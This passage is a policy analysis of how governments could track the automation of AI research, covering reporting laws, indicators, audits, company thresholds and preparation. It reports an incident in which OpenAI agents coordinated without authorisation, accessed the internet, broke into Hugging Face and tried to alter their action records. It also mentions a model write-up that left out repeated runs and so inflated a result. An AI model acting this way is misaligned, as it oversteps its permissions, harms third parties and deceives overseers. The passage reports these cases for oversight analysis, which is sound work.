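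| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Who receives the information | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | A risk framework covering models in development or use |
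| Forecasts | None required | None required | Estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers |

The two state laws are very similar. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must also explain in the framework how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

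Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model that escapes control. The definition does not cover faster research, so a company whose pace of progress had doubled would not have to report the doubling, though it would have to send the state a summary of any assessment it had made of the resulting dangers.

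A company can still create such a duty for itself. If its framework includes a threshold for accelerated research, the company must follow the framework and must not make materially misleading statements about doing so. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's regulators have somewhat more power than California's. California lets a company replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the office can also create further reporting requirements by regulation. The office could therefore ask for measures of research automation without a new law.

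The EU code is the only one of the three that requires companies to forecast. A company that signs it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework containing these estimates within five business days of the company confirming it. These estimates are close to what an overseer needs, but each company defines its own tiers, so dates from different companies may not be comparable.

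The reach of the EU's rules is less clear. The AI Act exempts some models used only in internal processes, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models with systemic risk, which include the most advanced ones, don't qualify. Toner and colleagues caution that the Act may still not cover internal use outside the EU, where the largest American companies do much of their research.

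Chan, Winter and colleagues concluded in September that mandatory reporting either covers internal research use inadequately or doesn't specify which indicators to report. This is true of the state laws, which cover internal use but don't specify any measure of research automation. The conclusion slightly underrates the EU code, because the dates it requires could help a forecaster. The code also lists forecasting trends in algorithmic efficiency as a way to analyse risks, though only as an example of a suitable method. Toner and colleagues likewise found that the EU code and SB 53 reveal little about how far automation has gone.

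### The companies' case for confidentiality

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help rivals go faster. That concern matters somewhat even to people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because a published method could speed up the whole industry. For similar reasons, both state laws let companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe and justify each redaction where they can, and they must keep the full text for five years.

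At the Georgetown workshop, participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. Some participants worried that a strict legal duty to share it could give company lawyers more say over what staff tell officials, and that a list of required figures could go out of date but remain law.

The usual reply is that companies could report confidentially. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which governments receive sensitive details and the public receives a more general account. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the US government under a common standard, and independent assessors to check the reports. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, and cite the redactions in METR's assessment.

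Other proposals would put inspectors inside the companies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It also suggests staff interviews and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Chan, Winter and colleagues also compare embedded auditors to bank supervisors. An inspector could notice a change between quarterly reports, which matters if capability doubles in less than a quarter.

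Confidential reporting largely addresses the concern that disclosure would help rivals, provided governments can keep the information secure. But independent forecasters and governments in countries without a leading AI company would still lack the data, and no outsider could check how officials had interpreted it. A trusted body with full access could publish its conclusions while keeping the data secret. Forecasters took METR's conclusions seriously under a similar arrangement.

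Employees could also speak up, but most whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and speeding up research is legal. Toner and colleagues therefore favour protections written for staff at AI companies, like those in SB 53.

### More research than people can read

An overseer with complete access would still face an enormous amount of material. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, compares what automated researchers write with what people can read:

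1. An AI agent on recent hardware produces about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents working continuously produce nearly a trillion a day.
2. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 600,000 words, so 1,000 people read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week.
3. The agents therefore produce about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has more than tripled each year, the ratio reaches about a million after four years.

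The speed in the first step of Lermen's estimate looks too high. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and that the agents generated 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens a second per agent. At that rate, 10,000 agents would produce about 400 times what 1,000 people could read. This would make Lermen's estimate more than 20 times too high, but people still could not read all the output.

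The same project also suggests that volume alone isn't a reason to worry. Nobody has to read 130 billion tokens to trust the solution, because a computer checked the final proof. Much AI research can be tested in a similar way, by running a new training recipe again and measuring the result. Such a test can establish that a method works, but not whether the gain came from a lucky idea or from a feedback loop that will continue, which overseers need to know to forecast progress.

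For questions like this, people have to rely on summaries, and AI systems increasingly write those too. Lermen argues that the summaries can only be trusted if the system writing them is reliable, which researchers don't yet know how to ensure. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, so a summary of it would have included the same inflated result. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few summaries turn out to be right.

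Companies already rely heavily on automated review. Agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts each week. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 of them as possibly harmful and filter these before a person sees any. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at the company examine about 50. This review checks for misbehaviour, not research quality, so it doesn't measure how well staff understand their results.

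This understanding shows signs of weakening. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They expect the quantity of AI's work to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

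### Testing whether staff understand their own research

Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers understand how their systems are built and tested, not merely know the facts. They didn't specify a test for this understanding, but Bodkin and colleagues propose one, a comprehension audit that resembles the oral examination for a doctorate.

1. Independent auditors work inside the company for months. They learn its methods and follow its code, experiments and use of computing time.
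2. They pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe. They may choose it at random, because it is important, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it.
3. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting soon enough that those people can't cram for it.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain what they did and why. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions.
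5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the staff can appeal.

For each important part of the work, at least one person must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and how the team made its decisions, but it doesn't have to be the same person for every part. The standard is slightly lower for the findings and their analysis, where nobody has to explain a model's behavior more deeply than the field as a whole understands it.

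A team fails if it has one critical gap in its knowledge or generally understands an important part of the work poorly. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the research, so learning it afterwards doesn't count. After a failure, the company must pause the release, internal or external, of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit may lose its right to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

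A modest number of audits can detect widespread ignorance. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Seventeen passes in a row would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%.

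Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing AI development. The auditors would need to be as expert as the researchers they examine, and such people are scarce. If only one company adopted the audits, it would also risk falling behind its competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedding outside auditors, who could carry out the audits.

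The audits would help forecasters only indirectly, because a team can understand everything it did last month without knowing how fast it will progress next year. But when a model scores far above the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did, overseers depend on the staff to explain why, and the explanation is of little use if the staff don't know the reason.

### When experts read the same evidence differently

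Toner and colleagues' report came out of a day-and-a-half workshop in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. People who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence, so the organisers concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance.

One of their examples has since been tested. At the time, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected models to the computer. By the end of 2025, AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on OSWorld, a test of computer use, so those who expected fast progress were closer to right. But a sceptic could still reply that AI is automating the tasks easiest to specify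 and grade, and that rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

The workshop's conclusion applies better to the future than to the present. METR's assessment changed experts' minds about how fast Anthropic was moving but did not settle what to expect in 2027 and 2028. Participants also agreed that more evidence would be very valuable, even though it would be hard to interpret.

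New data can help more when the two sides' theories lead to more different predictions about it. Suppose an overseer gives runaway progress a 10% chance, and companies file quarterly reports whose findings are each 1.2 times as likely if runaway progress is coming as if it isn't. Raising the chance to 50% would take about 12 reports, or three years, even if they all pointed the same way and provided independent evidence. If each report's findings were five times as likely, two reports would be more than enough.

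## Which indicators could still give warning

Two informative reports can do more for an overseer than a dozen vague ones, so it matters which figures the reports contain. A useful indicator would pass four tests:

- It moves before capability does, by more than the time it takes to report. If a figure moves nine months ahead of capability but companies report quarterly and need a month to prepare each report, it can be four months old when an overseer reads it. That leaves five months of warning.
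- Overseers can observe it, either directly or through someone they trust.
- Companies can't easily distort it. They may want to push a figure either way, since high automation can impress customers and recruits, while low automation attracts less attention from regulators.
- It keeps its meaning as automation grows. A figure that tracked progress well when people did the research may stop doing so once AI does most of it.

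### Chips, power and training compute

Developers have to buy chips and connect them to power before they can train anything, so changes in physical inputs show up early. Outsiders can count many of these inputs, and a company can't easily hide a large data centre. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

A company's total number of chips doesn't show how it uses them. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If a company moved a tenth of its chips from serving customers to running research agents, its data centres would look the same from outside.

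The compute used to train a particular model is more closely related to what the model can do, and the California and New York laws set a threshold for it of 10^26 calculations. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing their models' training compute in 2024.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse indicator of capability as methods improve. Suppose a legislator chooses 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute are dangerously capable. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model needs in later years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and if automation doubles that pace so that efficiency grows ninefold a year.

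| Years after the law | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows ninefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

If revising the law takes two years, the threshold will by then be nine times too high at the slower rate and 81 times too high at the faster one. The example may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up, because one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that efficiency has grown faster for the largest models than for small ones. The threshold would still pick out the companies with the largest training runs, which are the most likely to automate their research. It is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies must report, even though it poorly measures what their models can do.

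### Where the research money goes

Companies spend their research budgets on people, on compute for experiments, and on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, its total research effort grows at the average of these three inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the budget.

Suppose that in one year an AI company's staff grows 2.5-fold, its compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold and its use of AI researchers grows tenfold. If the company spends 30% of its budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI researchers, its research effort grows about 3.4-fold. If the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, it grows about 4.9-fold. An overseer who knew only that the use of AI researchers had grown tenfold could not tell which case applied.

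Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that companies spend on running AI for research. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended at 2% or 80%.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a simpler indicator, compute spending as a percentage of all research spending. Companies already have the numbers in their accounts, but the percentage can rise for reasons other than automation. If a company spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on everything else, and compute prices rise by 30%, buying the same amount of compute raises its share from 70% to about 75% with no extra automation.

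Companies spend money on AI researchers before those researchers make discoveries, so this indicator should change before capabilities do. A company could relabel some of its spending, but an auditor could check for this by comparing the accounts with records of what ran on the chips. The indicator becomes less useful only when compute already takes up nearly the whole budget.

### How much of the research AI does

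*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments rethink their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic may already have passed that point. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI led 26% of the company's research in August 2026. If that share kept rising as fast as it had since March, measured on the logistic scale, it would have reached 50% within two months.

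The share of research work done by AI becomes harder to interpret as it approaches 100%. If that work needs no human time, a rise from 26% to 27% increases what the same staff can do by only 1.4%, while a rise from 98% to 99% doubles it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Companies could partly fix this by reporting the share that people still do, because a fall from 2% to 1% is easy to recognise as a halving.

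They also propose two ways to track the tasks that AI may take over last. Each time a company makes a major decision, such as starting a large training run, staff would record whether AI proposed the options and whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. The company would also list what AI systems may do without human approval. Both could give earlier warning than the overall share. However, staff might be reluctant to admit how much they rely on AI, and human approval might be a formality.

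### Why lines of code mislead

Labour uplift should rise before capability does, because faster research now leads to better models later. Surveys are the cheapest way to estimate uplift, but people judge their own speed badly. In an early-2025 trial by METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Randomised trials are more reliable, but they are expensive, and their results depend on the participants' skill.

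The amount of code engineers produce seems more objective. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but that doesn't mean its engineers did eight times as much research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI speeds up only the coding, and they now divide their time in the most productive way. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one kind of work can replace another. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply at three values of this elasticity.

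| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend little time coding, so they must have become far faster at it to produce so much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

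Research also needs compute, so discovery speeds up by less than the labour uplift. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, an uplift of 2.8 makes discovery about 1.7 times as fast. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines of code for the same job, code output really rises 4.4-fold, the uplift is about 2.1 (with an elasticity of 1) and discovery is about 1.5 times as fast. If half of that code also has little value, discovery is only about 1.2 times as fast.

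The true effect could also be larger than 1.7, since AI helps with work other than coding. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with anything from a slight to a large acceleration. Code volume is the easiest of these indicators to inflate, because agents can write as many lines as anyone asks for.

### Algorithmic efficiency and the slope of an index

A company can often measure algorithmic efficiency early, because it tests new methods in small training runs before using them in a large model. If efficiency normally triples in a year, it grows about 1.7-fold in six months. At twice that pace, it would triple in six months. The company might see that difference before it finishes a large model that uses the new methods.

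Small runs can be misleading, however. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. They also point out that the compute needed to reach a given score can fall while the best achievable score stays the same.

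Estimates of efficiency growth for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, so outsiders can't currently use them to detect a doubling of the pace. An auditor with access to a company's training records could do much better. The auditor would have to choose the target scores in advance, or the company could pick the ones that gave the answer it wanted. The auditor would also have to replace the targets as they became too easy.

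The slope of a capabilities index lags behind the other indicators because it depends on finished models and their scores. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) noted in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an assessment for the think tank IFP, that Anthropic's recent models had set a higher trend on the company's own index. But Epoch AI's public index still showed no recent speed-up in August.

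A company can raise its index score by training models on tasks that resemble the tests, and the score becomes less precise as models near the maximum on those tests. But an index can reveal an acceleration from any cause, including one nobody thought to monitor. An index is therefore better for confirming an acceleration than for giving early warning of one.

### Generation time

Growth can speed up when generation time, the time between one model starting to help with research and its successor doing so, gets shorter. A company could measure this by recording both dates, but outsiders see only release dates. Fist and Khan, in a shorter version of the IFP assessment, say that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them.

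Shorter intervals between model releases don't always mean faster progress. A company that releases improvements half as large and twice as often is progressing at the same pace. Companies also decide what counts as a new model, and that decision becomes arbitrary if they update one model continuously. An auditor could avoid both problems by measuring how long a company takes to achieve a gain of fixed size.

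Generation time should become more informative as automation grows, because it will depend less on how fast people work. If training runs shortened from three months to one, an overseer would have reason to expect faster progress before it appeared in public scores.

### Incidents inside companies

Incidents can reveal what unreleased models are able to do. In July 2026 OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working separately on cybersecurity tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions.

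Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. One bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate AI research.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of progress. If a company runs ten times as many agents and each is as likely to misbehave as before, incidents rise tenfold. If its monitors improve from catching 50% of incidents to 80%, reported incidents rise by 60% even though the agents haven't changed. A company that looks less carefully will report fewer incidents, and more capable agents may be better at hiding what they do. Detailed reports of single incidents are more useful to a forecaster than the total.

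### How the indicators compare

| Indicator | Moves before capability? | Can overseers observe it? | Hard to game? | Keeps its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since it misses better methods |
| Training compute of a model | Slightly | Only if disclosed | Fairly | No, if the threshold is fixed |
| Split of research spending | Yes | Through companies | Fairly, with an auditor | Yes, until compute takes nearly everything |
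| AI's share of research | Somewhat | Through companies | No | Poorly near 100% |
| Labour uplift | Somewhat | Through companies | Trials yes, surveys no | Partly |
| Lines of code | Somewhat | Through companies | No | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Slightly | Through companies | Fairly, with an auditor | Yes, with updated targets |
| Slope of a capabilities index | No | Yes, for released models | Partly | Until the tests saturate |
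| Generation time | Somewhat | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Internal incidents | Sometimes | If companies report them | No | No, as it depends on monitoring |

No indicator passes all four tests. Those that are easiest for outsiders to see provide the least information about automation, and nearly all the others depend on information from the companies.

The most useful pair of indicators is probably the share of spending that goes to running AI and the growth of algorithmic efficiency, if someone outside the company checks both. If the share rose and efficiency then began to grow faster, that would be good evidence of feedback. If the share rose and efficiency didn't respond, the company might be wasting compute, or research might be getting harder. Public data on chips would help check the totals.

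### What researchers want companies to report

In March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in four groups:

- Five come from experiments: AI's performance on research tasks, comparisons between AI, people and mixed teams, tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage, tests for misbehaviour, and gains in compute efficiency.
- Two come from surveys, one about how much faster AI makes staff and the other about AI's part in major decisions.
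- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-written work contains under different levels of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.
- Four describe the organisation: the number and performance of its researchers, how it divides its compute, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and what AI may do without approval.

Researchers who have proposed measures of AI research automation acknowledge that many of these measures lag, because they track automation that has already happened. The researchers consider tests of AI on research tasks a leading indicator, but an imprecise one.

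In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues organised their proposals around what policymakers need to know. To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, policymakers would need to know what limits research and how strong its returns are. To detect the start of one, they would need to know AI's share of research contributions and the pace of progress. Other reports would cover how companies decide to use AI systems more widely in research and how they oversee those systems.

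Cunningham and colleagues base their data requests on their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They ask for the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by seniority and role, spending on experiments and on running AI, and trials of how much each gain in capability helps researchers. They would also like companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, to find out how well one can replace the other. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

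| Information | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Chan, Winter and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split of spending or compute by use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of research contributions made by AI | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Labour uplift | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether compute limits research | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI's part in major decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
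| Incidents with internal systems | Yes | Yes | No |

All three papers recommend tracking efficiency growth and the split of resources, the two indicators that do best on the four tests. They didn't reach this agreement independently, though, because Alan Chan led the first two papers and commented on the third, and the September paper's request about spending relies on Cunningham and colleagues.

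The proposals differ more on who should receive the data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, while Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and auditors. Cunningham and colleagues chose figures they think companies could publish. Fist and colleagues also prefer publication but oppose a legal duty to publish this kind of data. They would reserve such duties for risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how models should behave.

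Voluntary publication would get the figures to independent forecasters soonest. But a company could stop publishing as soon as the figures became awkward, which is when overseers would need them most.

### Two companies' thresholds

An indicator helps an overseer only if a change in it leads to a decision. AI companies have written some rules for themselves that link such changes to decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

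The lower threshold, "High", applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The company must then have strong security controls. The upper one, "Critical", applies when either of two conditions holds:

- OpenAI has an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The framework calls this the leading indicator.
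- AI brings about a full generation of improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The framework calls this the lagging indicator.

OpenAI must then stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold, by comparison, is a doubling of the pace.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows development to continue above its critical level for AI research. Along with security for the model, it requires safeguards against misbehaviour, but only before external release or high-risk internal use. To give early warning, the framework also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, designed to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

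The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to grow with the pace of progress. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs another three months to respond. If its models gain 15 points a year on an index, as Anthropic's did on the older trend, the alert threshold has to be 7.5 points below the critical level. At the newer rate of 29 points a year, it has to be 14.5 points below. If the company kept the old gap, its models would reach the critical level before its response was ready.

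OpenAI and Google DeepMind each judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI for not defining "superhuman research scientist". A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind can also use evidence about how much AI is speeding up its own research. This may be the best evidence available, but outsiders can't check it.

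### Leaving time to respond

A trigger based on the pace of progress can come late. With the central estimates, the growth equation diverges after 16.65 months, and once the pace has risen to P times its starting level, 16.65/P months remain. A trigger set at twice the starting pace therefore leaves about eight months, and one set at five times that pace leaves about three.

If OpenAI's lagging condition worked as in this example and required three months at five times the pace, about ten days would remain when the company met it. OpenAI's leading indicator or its lower threshold might give earlier warning, but only if the company recognised in time that it had reached one of them.

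The table shows the highest pace at which a response can start and still be ready before the formula diverges.

| Time the response takes | If overseers recognise the pace at once | If recognition takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 months | 5.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 17 times | 4.2 times |

A response that takes twelve months would have to start when progress is at 1.1 times its normal pace, which no overseer could distinguish from noise. The table shows that overseers should choose a trigger by working back from how long the response takes, but not how much time is left today, because the equation assumes full automation.

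Overseers can also use several triggers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests using its 50% figure to trigger a reassessment, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Overseers could require more frequent reports on weak evidence, send auditors into a company on stronger evidence, and limit research only when several indicators agree.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

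In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and colleagues found three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to control the pace is a good way to address those risks. The letter gave no specific justification for any of these claims.

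In the IFP assessment, Fist and colleagues found some empirical support for the first claim. They cite a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, four years later than the companies' own target. The other two claims rest mostly on qualitative arguments, but the researchers could not rule them out and concluded that some preparation was justified.

One proposal is conditional pacing. Governments would decide in advance which automated research is likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute towards safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. Under this scheme, AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now.

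Setting thresholds in advance could make agreement easier. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate can accept a rule for a case they don't expect, while people who fear an acceleration get a commitment before it starts. Without them, the response to a crisis may be hasty. Fist and Khan give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also stop people from using AI to solve other problems.

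Many measures also take a long time to put in place. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to have at least $84 million a year and staff working inside AI companies. They want prototypes of technology that could verify compliance with an international agreement. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose emergency plans, war games and procedures for pausing particular research workloads in data centres. A trigger set at twice the normal pace might leave a government eight months to respond, which is too short to create most of these.

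There are also strong reasons not to act on weak signals. Slower AI progress could delay new medicines and economic growth, and the research might not have been dangerous. Automation might only keep progress at its current rate. Restrictions could put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. If crossing a threshold would hurt companies, they would also have a reason to distort the figures used to measure it.

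Most of these objections apply to restricting research, not to preparing for it. Fist and colleagues try to separate the two with criteria for early measures. These measures should be cheap or useful even if the risks never appear, and should avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Preparation could still lead to misuse, since a government with the power to slow research may be tempted to use it too soon.

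But preparation also reduces the need to act on weak signals. If an overseer needs three months to recognise a change and twelve months to respond, it has to start when the pace is 1.1 times normal. If preparation cuts the response to three months, the overseer can wait until the pace is 2.8 times normal, when the evidence should be much clearer. People who worry about restricting AI research on thin evidence therefore have a good reason to support preparing to act quickly.
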